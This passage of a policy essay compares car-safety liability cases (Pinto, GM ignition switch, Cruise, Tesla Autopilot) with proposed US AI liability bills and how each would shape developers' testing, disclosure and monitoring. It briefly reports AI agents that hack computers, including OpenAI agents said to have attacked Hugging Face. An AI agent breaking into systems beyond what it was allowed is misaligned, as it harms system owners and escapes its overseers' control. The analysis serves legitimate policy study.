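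The best-known document about the Pinto is a 1973 memo in which Ford staff valued a human life at $200,000. They wrote it for NHTSA, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. They estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, a benefit they valued at $49.5 million. They put the cost at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million in total.

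In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the usual story about this memo. The memo covered cars and light trucks sold by the whole industry and had nothing to do with rear-end crashes. Its figure for the value of a life came from NHTSA. Ford had been selling the Pinto for more than two years when the memo was written, so the memo can't have influenced the original design, and the Grimshaw jury never saw it. Schwartz also found that far fewer people had died than was commonly believed. NHTSA had counted 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after a rear impact, while press reports had suggested hundreds.

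Schwartz's corrections don't clear Ford. The jury saw a different report, discussed at a management meeting in April 1971, on how much Ford would save by putting off improvements to its fuel tanks. Rough arithmetic suggests why a company might have put them off. The $15.30 fix would have cost about $23 million for the 1.5 million cars that Ford eventually recalled. Gray's family received about $560,000, so 27 similar awards would have come to $15 million, less than the fix. Compensating four survivors with injuries as expensive as Grimshaw's would have raised the total above the cost of the fix, even without punitive damages.

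Ford wrote its calculation for a regulator, using the regulator's own figure, and it became the most famous proof of the company's callousness. The juror experiments described earlier suggest that this reaction was predictable, and Ford's managers could have wrongly concluded that they should stop writing such things down. But the evidence that hurt Ford most in court was the failed crash tests. Ford had run them partly to see whether the Pinto would meet a proposed federal standard, and a company can't easily skip tests that its regulator is about to require.

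### The General Motors ignition switch

In a 2008 training presentation, General Motors (GM) told its engineers to avoid 69 words and phrases in their writing, including "defect", "safety" and "rolling sarcophagus". Instead of calling something a defect, they could write that it "does not perform to design". Some staff took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

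By then GM had been selling cars with a dangerous ignition switch for years. An engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than the specification allowed. If the driver's knee bumped the key or the key ring was heavy, the switch could slip out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. GM received complaints about stalling from 2004 but treated it as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. In 2005 it rejected a fix that would have cost about a dollar per car.

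A private lawsuit exposed the defect. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. Her parents' lawyer hired an engineer, who compared the ignition switch from her car with a new replacement. Both had the same part number, but the new one took more force to turn. Someone at GM had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the number, which made it much harder for GM's own investigators to work out why older cars were crashing more. GM settled with the Meltons in 2013 and began recalling cars in February 2014, eventually about 2.6 million. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

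GM paid about $600 million through that fund and $900 million to settle a criminal case, hundreds of times what the fix would have cost. The prospect of paying such sums did not deter the delay because, for years, the people who could have ordered a recall did not connect the switch with the airbags. Avoiding the word "safety" can only have made that connection harder to make. GM's lawyers settled several earlier cases and were warned by outside lawyers that a jury might award punitive damages, but they did not bring the problem to senior management until very late. Bell writes in *Recalling the Lawyers* that the legal profession has thought much less about lawyers' duties when dealing with agencies such as NHTSA than about their duties in court.

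The scandal changed carmakers' behaviour for a while. They recalled nearly 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, a record, according to a count cited by Steinzor (2015).

### How often lawsuits lead to recalls

*The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examines the GM case and five other recalls that followed lawsuits, including the one for Takata's exploding airbags. Reynolds argues that lawyers find defects that regulators and sometimes even manufacturers did not know about, because they can demand documents, question staff under oath and pay experts to dismantle parts. *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue, reports his finding that recalls that follow litigation are on average four times larger than others, and that most involve more dangerous defects.

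The size of those recalls is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers prefer defects that have injured many people, and such defects would tend to produce large recalls even without lawsuits. The figure also doesn't show what share of recalls lawsuits cause. The Melton case is stronger evidence, since NHTSA had considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and decided against it.

Lawyers can also keep quiet about a danger. By 1996, some lawyers suing over Firestone tyres that came apart on Ford Explorers had noticed a pattern. They did not tell NHTSA, partly because they feared that an investigation that found no defect would hurt their cases. More than 200 people eventually died in crashes linked to the tyres, most of them after 1996.

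Courts often seal the evidence too. Regulators can demand sealed documents, but only if they know the documents exist. David Friedman, a former NHTSA official, called this a catch-22 in a Reuters investigation, reprinted by Lincoln Daily News as *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators*. Victor Schwartz, who has defended companies in such cases, replied that publicity about a lawsuit is enough to alert an agency. That may be true of a large group of cases, like those against OpenAI, but much less so of a single case that settles early.

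A recall can lead to further lawsuits. Morgan Lewis (2025) describes a case against the carmaker FCA in which a court let fraud claims proceed despite a recall with free repairs. At that stage, two technical bulletins were enough to show that the company had known about the problem before it sold the cars. Even so, *The Continuing Rise of Post Recall Consumer Class Actions*, by defence lawyers at Cozen O'Connor, advises manufacturers to recall promptly and to assume that claimants will obtain their messages about the recall.

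### Reports that don't depend on a lawsuit

Congress responded to the Firestone deaths by passing the TREAD Act in October 2000. McDonald's *Don't TREAD on Me* criticises it as a hasty law written for the coming elections. The Act's most useful idea was the early-warning report. Every three months, larger manufacturers must send NHTSA the number of customer complaints, warranty claims and internal field reports for each model, along with claims about deaths and injuries. They must also report safety recalls abroad. Before the Firestone recall, Ford had replaced Explorer tyres in three other countries without having to tell NHTSA.

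A manufacturer must file these reports whether or not anyone sues, and filing doesn't require it to admit, or even believe, that its product is defective. Under the older rule, Ford and Firestone could say they had nothing to report because they had not decided that the tyres had a safety defect. Counts are also harder to soften than descriptions. GM's engineers could avoid the word "defect", but the company still had to count each death claim.

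The reports work only if companies send them and someone reads them. Honda left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its reports between 2003 and 2014 and paid a $70 million penalty. GM sent its reports to NHTSA, but the agency still missed the ignition switch defect.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are closer to the older rule, since a frontier developer reports an incident after deciding that it meets a narrow definition. Neither law requires a developer to regularly count events such as complaints that its chatbot encouraged self-harm. Such counts would be noisy, but a sudden rise after an update could reveal a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy before anyone had explained it.

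### Releasing a driverless car city by city

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for releasing AI software in stages. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in suburban Phoenix in 2020. It started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023 and reached Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta over the next two years. In a new city, it typically tests with employees first, then carries selected passengers, then opens to everyone.

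Expanding gradually lets Waymo find flaws while its fleet is fairly small. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because a tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle and the cars' shared software wrongly predicted its path. Waymo updated its fleet and formally recalled the old software in 444 cars. Two years later it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses, so expanding gradually did not catch every flaw.

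The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had two injury claims, while human drivers would be expected to have 26 over the same distance. This is strong evidence about ordinary accidents but weak evidence about deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was below average.

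Waymo can also stage its release by location, an option that a frontier developer lacks. Ramakrishnan contrasts foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots, with narrow models that might drive a car or diagnose a disease but not both. A car approved only for Phoenix stays there, but even a model's first thousand customers can use it for almost anything.

### How Cruise lost its permits

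Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, expanded faster. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public. In August 2023, its regulators let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise cut its San Francisco fleet by half. Meanwhile, Cruise was starting services in other cities.

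On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise staff tried to show officials a video of the whole event, but the connection kept failing, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

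The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented them. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and then recalled the software in all 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. A law firm hired by Cruise found poor judgment and hostility to regulators but no deliberate plan to deceive them. In a later agreement with federal prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation.

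| Consequence for Cruise | Amount |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission penalty | $112,500 |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 |
| Settlement with the pedestrian, according to press reports | $8–12 million |
| GM's spending on Cruise before it abandoned robotaxis in December 2024 | Over $10 billion |

The fines were trivial, and the settlement was small for a company of this size. GM gave up partly because running robotaxis was expensive and competition was growing, so the crash accounts for only part of the last figure. But Cruise lost a year because it had lost its permits and regulators' trust, and Waymo moved far ahead in that time. An honest account on 3 October would probably have led to a recall and perhaps a shorter suspension.

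### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA fined Cruise under a June 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order and extended that deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of many less serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and of driverless-car crashes that cause only very minor damage.

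The extra days may improve the first report, since companies often know little on the day after a crash. But the order still favours companies that don't look for crashes, because it covers only those they know about. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, even if its cars are safer. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents have the same problem unless they also require monitoring. NHTSA publishes the reports, though it has withheld the descriptions of Tesla's crashes as confidential at Tesla's request.

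### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed but needs a driver to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash threw Benavides Leon 75 feet, killing her, and seriously injured Angulo.

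Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn, after settling separately with McGee. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one design claim was that Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot on roads it could not handle, including this one. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Both claims concern limits on use, like those a frontier developer sets when it releases a model in stages.

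Tesla replied that it had warned drivers through the owner's manual and messages telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, according to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries. Stempel (2025) reports that the judge, Beth Bloom, let the claim go to trial partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. The plaintiffs partly blamed the name "Autopilot" for such expectations. The warnings never reached Benavides Leon and Angulo because, like most victims of a cyberattack, they were not users of the product.

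The trial also became a dispute about evidence. Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the car, and connects them with the punitive award. A frontier developer that claims to have lost a conversation runs a similar risk, because the user may have kept a copy.

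In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused to settle this case for $60 million, courts had dismissed many similar cases, and Tesla had settled others before trial.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, 2026). If that limit applies to Tesla's share, the total would fall to about $172 million. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or apply a similar limit from Florida law, arguing that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). A Florida bill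 to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had stalled in March. Tesla has continued to settle other cases, including one over another Autopilot death in September (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026).

The division of blame matters for how companies design automated systems. The jury put the victims' losses at about $130 million, and Tesla owed a third of that because McGee was supposed to be in control. If a Waymo car had caused the same crash, there would have been no driver to share the blame. Keeping a human nominally in charge can therefore cut the compensation a company owes by two thirds, whether or not that person can realistically supervise the machine. An AI developer has a similar reason to make users approve every action an agent takes, even if it knows that most users will approve without reading.

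### What changed the companies' behaviour

Waymo was more careful than Cruise, probably because the companies' managers had different views of how much a bad accident would damage public trust and how much a delay would cost. Technical limits also slowed Waymo, which had to map each city and test its cars there. Liability cannot explain the difference, because the same law applied to both companies. California's permits cannot explain it either, because Waymo had already moved slowly in Arizona, which required little more than a company's assurance that its cars could obey traffic law.

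Regulators with power over permits responded to problems much faster than courts did. California stopped Cruise 22 days after its crash, while the verdict on Tesla's crash came more than six years after the event. In December 2025 the California DMV also threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and within about two months Tesla had dropped the name from its marketing in the state. The *Benavides* verdict may have helped, but Tesla had kept using the name for a decade despite earlier lawsuits over it.

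Companies usually fixed software through recalls, often before any court judgment. In December 2023, after a federal investigation lasting more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger alerts for inattentive drivers through an online update. Some cars crashed after receiving the update, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was good enough. A company is more willing to accept a recall when the remedy is cheap, but this also lets it choose a remedy that is too weak.

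Lawsuits did more to establish what the companies had known. Without the Meltons' engineer, GM might have kept selling replacement parts under a number that hid the change, and the *Benavides* jury would have had a less complete account of the crash without the hacker. NHTSA can demand documents and inspect cars, so it could have found both facts, but it had less reason than the families to keep investigating a single accident.

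## Current proposals and what each would reward

American legislators have proposed two main ways to change who pays for harm done by AI. Some bills would widen liability by giving victims more claims or making existing claims easier to prove. Others would limit liability for developers that, in return, take steps such as publishing test results or passing an audit. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, recommends studying how to combine different approaches.

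The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, think it would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. Few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does damage, and an agent's behaviour depends on both its developer and its user.

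On 9 October 2026 the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure of a breach. Threatening companies just after one has disclosed a breach could make the next more hesitant to do so, unless the penalty for silence is clearly worse than the penalty for disclosing.

### Treating AI systems as products

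Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would settle the question in *Garcia* by classifying AI systems as products. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and victims could then sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products.

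The sponsors' best argument is that the bill leaves safety decisions to developers, who know the most about their products. Durbin and Hawley point out that the bill does not prescribe any steps developers must take. A company can run a pilot if that would prevent an injury more cheaply than a filter. The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which helps bring product liability suits.

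Much of the bill resembles existing law. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill's negligence test, "failure to exercise reasonable care". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a claimant could also show that the developer had a reasonable alternative design. The law firm notes that the bill refers to the "development or process used to produce" the system, where product law normally refers to "manufacturing". That wording might help a claimant whose complaint is about how the company trained or tested its model, a kind of complaint Ramakrishnan thinks product law handles badly.

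Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. This worry is more serious for small developers than for frontier companies, because the bill covers developers of any size and defines AI systems broadly enough to include a spam filter.

According to Durbin and Hawley, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This would help past victims, but it cannot make a company more careful about a model it has already released. It could also make old test reports and chat logs riskier to keep, giving a company that expected the bill to pass a reason to delete some of them now.

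In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would allow claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty, including for financial loss and damaged reputations. Claimants would not need to identify a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". This would help people harmed by a dangerous AI behaviour that nobody yet knows how to remove.

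Blackburn's draft would also discourage developers from avoiding testing. The Department of Energy would evaluate advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part could be fined at least $1 million a day. If the government's tests were good enough to find a danger, a company could no longer keep it out of the record by not looking for it. The draft's annual audits of high-risk systems would do less for safety, because they check for bias, including political bias. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Barnes & Thornburg described it on 20 March.

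Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Third parties need this help most because warnings to users rarely protect them. The bill's effect on developers' behaviour would depend on what injured third parties had to prove. Also on 7 October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

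### Agents that hack

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley promoted a narrower proposal about AI agents that break into computers. He and Senator Chris Murphy call it the AI Agent Accountability Act. On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as forthcoming. Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

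The proposal would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to create civil and criminal liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarises its tests. A company or person operating an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent this. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

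Under this rule, a developer would gain little by not testing its model for hacking ability. It is widely known in the industry that frontier models can hack, so a court would probably decide that the developer should have known its model could. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and giving the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, would be good evidence that they were.

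Unlike American product liability law, the proposal could also cover agents that a company uses only internally, such as the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent. He thought state negligence law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support civil claims. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury.

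Other witnesses wanted Congress to regulate how companies develop models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, proposed giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development. This would put evaluators inside a company even if its lawyers objected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, proposed making companies disclose their incident logs.

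### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills, which have no legal force unless a state adopts them. One of them, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, would define frontier models as products and list what courts should consider when deciding whether a model is defective.

The list rewards several kinds of staged release. A court would consider whether the developer controlled access, including business partners' access, in a way that suited the model's risks, and whether it retested the model after a "change in deployment configuration". Opening a model to the public after a pilot with ten banks is arguably such a change.

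The bill's other main tests are as follows:

- **State of the art.** Courts would take account of what was possible at the time. But following the state of the art "shall not by itself preclude a finding of defectiveness" if the model fell short of the bill's standards for human control, safeguards and testing.
- **Testing.** Tests before release should be "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence".
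- **Warnings.** The duty would cover risks that the developer "knew or should have known" about.
- **Records.** The developer would have to keep test results, logs of the model's behaviour and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case.

The record-keeping rule is the most useful part of the bill. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence only if it exists. The institute's bill would require records "sufficient to establish" how the developer tested its model, so a developer that never ran a test could not comply. The weakness is again privacy, because six years of behaviour logs could include millions of people's conversations.

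The bill also deals well with companies that put a human only nominally in charge. Tesla owed only a third of the victims' losses in *Benavides* because a driver was supposed to be supervising the car. Under the model bill, a control that is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions" would not by itself protect the developer. For example, an approval button would be a weak defence if the user had to approve 500 actions an hour.

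The institute's other bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies control the evidence, and that the law already imposes strict liability for blasting and toxic chemicals.

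The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months. A chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year might reach the threshold, which would change the law that applies to all 100 families. The first 99 to sue would not yet know whether they had to prove a defect. Lawyers would have a strong reason to look for more cases before settling any.

The bill would make developers of open-weight models liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. This would remove some of the advantage of giving up control, though victims would still have to trace an attack to the right model. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so as training methods improve, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and not be covered.

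### Immunity for developers that disclose

A safe harbour protects defendants from some claims if they meet stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in 2025 in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would cover errors an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Congress has not passed the bill, which was written to take effect on 1 December 2025.

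Under U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil claims over such errors if it did three things:

1. It published a model card before deployment, describing the training data, tests, limitations and safeguards.
2. It published the model specification, which includes hidden instructions to the model and the guidance given to people who rated its answers during training.
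3. It gave professionals clear documents about the product's known limitations and failures.

The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after deploying a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode". It would lose its immunity if missing the deadline caused a later injury. It would have no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and victims could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

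The best case for the bill resembles the one for the learned-intermediary rule on drugs. A doctor knows the patient, can check the model's suggestion and carries malpractice insurance. She often lacks good information about when the model fails, which the developer has. According to Lummis's findings, uncertainty about liability also keeps useful tools out of medicine and law. A developer that feared unlimited claims might refuse to supply doctors, as DuPont stopped supplying materials for implants.

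The RISE Act would require more openness than SB 53. A developer's model card would have to be at least as rigorous as its peers' cards, so one company's better report would raise the standard for the others. The card would also have to disclose failures such as inventing court cases, whereas SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks.

The bill would let a developer redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and the developer would have to explain each redaction in writing. Unlike the California and New York laws, the bill has no exception for cybersecurity or public safety. A developer that wanted the immunity might therefore have to publish the exact instructions its model uses to recognise a request for help with a virus, and criminals could use them to work around the safeguard.

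Patients would also lose protection when the doctor had done nothing wrong. If a model misread a scan in a way that no reasonable doctor would notice, the developer would be immune and the doctor would not have been careless, so the patient might get nothing. This will happen more often as models become better than the professionals who are supposed to check them. The vaccine bargain at least gave injured families a fund to claim from.

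### Certificates, safety reports and compliance

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence, but not proof, that a product was safe enough. Some states give it more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its design met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the danger, unless the claimant shows that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government. The institute's product bill would keep the usual rule, so that compliance with a regulation or voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability".

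State senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025 to let the attorney general license private bodies that would certify AI models. In an early version, if a model was certified when it injured someone, its developer could use the certificate as a defence. The bill did not pass the state senate that year.

Its supporters reasonably argued that a specialist body can revise its tests every few months, whereas a legislature might take years, and that a developer is more likely to pay for demanding tests if it knows what it will get for passing them. But a developer can choose the most lenient certifier. Weil's objection to letting developers hire their own evaluators applies here, since a certifier that fails too many models will lose customers. A state could reduce this problem by assigning certifiers to developers, or by making a certifier pay part of the damages when a model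 it approved causes harm.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have required much less of frontier developers in return for protection from liability. A developer that had published safety reports would not have been liable for very large disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead requires annual audits.

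OpenAI supported SB 3444 in 2026, while Anthropic opposed it as too generous to companies like itself. OpenAI has been less specific about the bills in Congress. Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing, and OpenAI said the invitation had arrived five days beforehand. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". A company can sincerely want that and still prefer not to pay for accidents. Hawley has accused AI companies of denying responsibility for their products while trying to write the rules themselves.

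### When a safe harbour makes developers more careful

Whether immunity improves safety depends on what a developer must do to earn it and on how well victims can sue a developer that lacks it. In an invented example, a model would cause $40 million of harm. A safety report would cost $1 million and prevent none of it. Thorough testing would cost $5 million and reduce the harm to $25 million. After testing, an additional safeguard would cost another $4 million and reduce the harm to $15 million.

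The table gives the developer's cheapest choice under each rule and the harm that remains.

| Rule | Victims would normally recover half their losses | Victims would normally recover a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Tests and adds the safeguard: $15 million | Does nothing: $40 million |
| Immunity for publishing a report | Publishes the report only: $40 million | Publishes the report only: $40 million |
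| Immunity for thorough testing | Tests only: $25 million | Tests only: $25 million |

If victims can recover half their losses, ordinary liability works best. The developer expects to pay $16.5 million if it tests and adds the safeguard, compared with $20 million if it does nothing. Immunity for testing makes the public less safe in this case, because a developer that becomes immune by testing has no financial reason to add the safeguard.

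If victims can recover only a fifth of their losses, the developer would rather skip testing and pay them $8 million than test and pay $10 million, half for the tests and half in damages. Offering immunity in exchange for testing would then persuade it to test. A safe harbour is therefore most useful for harms that are hard to prove, such as cyberattacks, and least useful where the evidence is good, as when a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself. In both cases, granting immunity in exchange for a worthless report is bad policy.

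Legislators could avoid the first problem by offering less protection than immunity. For example, a developer that passed an independent test might be exempt from punitive damages but still owe compensation. It would then have a reason to buy the safeguard as well. It would also have less to fear from its own test results, since a jury could not use them to justify punitive damages.

### What a developer could get away with

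The following table compares how the proposals would affect a developer's choices. It assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes.

| Proposal | Staged release | Candid disclosure | Monitoring | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Some reward, as evidence of care | Rewards warnings, but test results can help claimants | Some reward | Write less down |
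| Blackburn's draft | Some reward, as evidence of care | The government would learn some results anyway | Some reward | Prepare models for the government's tests |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Rewards limits on who can use a hacking model | Little reward | Rewards watching for hacking | Leave customers to operate risky agents |
| Institute's product bill | Rewards access controls and repeated tests | Rewards telling customers about known risks | Strong reward | Produce thick files of easy tests |
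| Institute's catastrophe bill | Strong reward | Little reward | Strong reward for preventing disasters | Train just below the computing threshold |
| RISE Act | None | Strong reward | Discourages it | Publish everything it knows and avoid learning more |
| SB 813, early version | Depends on the certifier | Depends on the certifier | Depends on the certifier | Choose a lenient certifier |
| Illinois SB 3444 | None | Rewards publication more than candour | None | Publish vague reports |

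The RISE Act discourages monitoring because its 30-day deadline for updating documents starts when the developer "discovers" a failure. The bill does not mention failures that the developer should have discovered. A company that reviews thousands of conversations a day will keep finding problems that require updates, which it could avoid by reviewing none. Congress could fix this by starting the 30 days when a reasonable developer would have found the failure.

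The institute's product bill does the most to reward all three kinds of conduct, but its long list of factors makes cases hard to predict. A developer could do most of what the list recommends and still lose because a jury thought its testers were not independent enough. Developers have less reason to do these things well if they see little connection between their conduct and the damages they pay. Courts could reduce the uncertainty by deciding early cases in detail, but only if some of those cases don't settle.

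### A failure found a week after launch

Suppose a developer launches a general-purpose model on 1 June, with a model card and all the other documents the RISE Act requires. On 8 June its staff find that the model sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, and so recommends 2.2 times the correct dose of a medicine. The developer tells nobody and leaves the model running until August. Four children suffer overdoses.

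| Date of overdose | Who asked the model | RISE Act | Institute's product bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | A paediatrician | Immune | Liable if the court thinks the missed error made the model defective |
| 25 June | A paediatrician | Immune, unless its silence was reckless | Probably liable |
| 25 June | A parent | No immunity | Probably liable |
| 20 July | A paediatrician | No immunity, if an update would have prevented the overdose | Probably liable |

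The overdoses on 25 June matter most because they fall before 8 July, the RISE Act's deadline for the developer to update its documents. The developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had decided a month was fast enough. The child's lawyers would reply that hiding a potentially fatal dosing error is reckless when a warning would take an hour to write. They would have the better argument, but the family should not have to win that argument. A shorter deadline for dangerous failures, such as three days, would be an easy improvement.

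The RISE Act also does not require the developer to fix anything. If the developer discloses the error in its documents on 9 June, it can keep its immunity while the model continues to give wrong doses to any doctor who did not read the update. Under the institute's bill, a court would consider whether the developer investigated the problem promptly and updated or withdrew the model.

Now suppose the developer stops the model from calculating doses on 8 June and warns every doctor the next day. Under the AI LEAD Act, it could still owe compensation for the overdose on 4 June, and its staff's report would help prove the flaw existed. But claims under the Act could go to federal court, where the rules of evidence would usually stop the family from using the fix to prove a defect. Acting quickly would also prevent the three later claims. The bill therefore gives the developer good reason to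 fix a flaw it has found, but less reason to look for one.

The institute's catastrophe bill would apply only after 500 serious injuries. If 20 children were seriously injured each day, the developer would reach that threshold after 25 days and become strictly liable for all the injuries, including those in the first week. This would give it a strong reason to stop the model early. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that had published its safety reports might have been protected once the disaster became large enough, but probably not if it had known about the error for weeks.

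A certificate under the early version of SB 813 could have protected the developer throughout, unless the certifier required the developer to report new failures and withdrew the certificate. The AI Agent Accountability Act would be irrelevant because no hacking occurred.

### Whether federal law would override state claims

Most victims of AI sue under state law, so Congress could change their rights by overriding it. The RISE Act would block any state claim that falls within its immunity. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still give victims more protection. Blackburn's draft would generally preserve "a body of common law", which includes most negligence and product liability law. Some of its provisions, however, would override conflicting state laws.

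Blackburn's bill would also repeal Section 230 of the Communications Act two years after the bill became law. Section 230 protects websites from many claims about what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it also protects companies from claims about what their chatbots say, and repeal would make that question moot.

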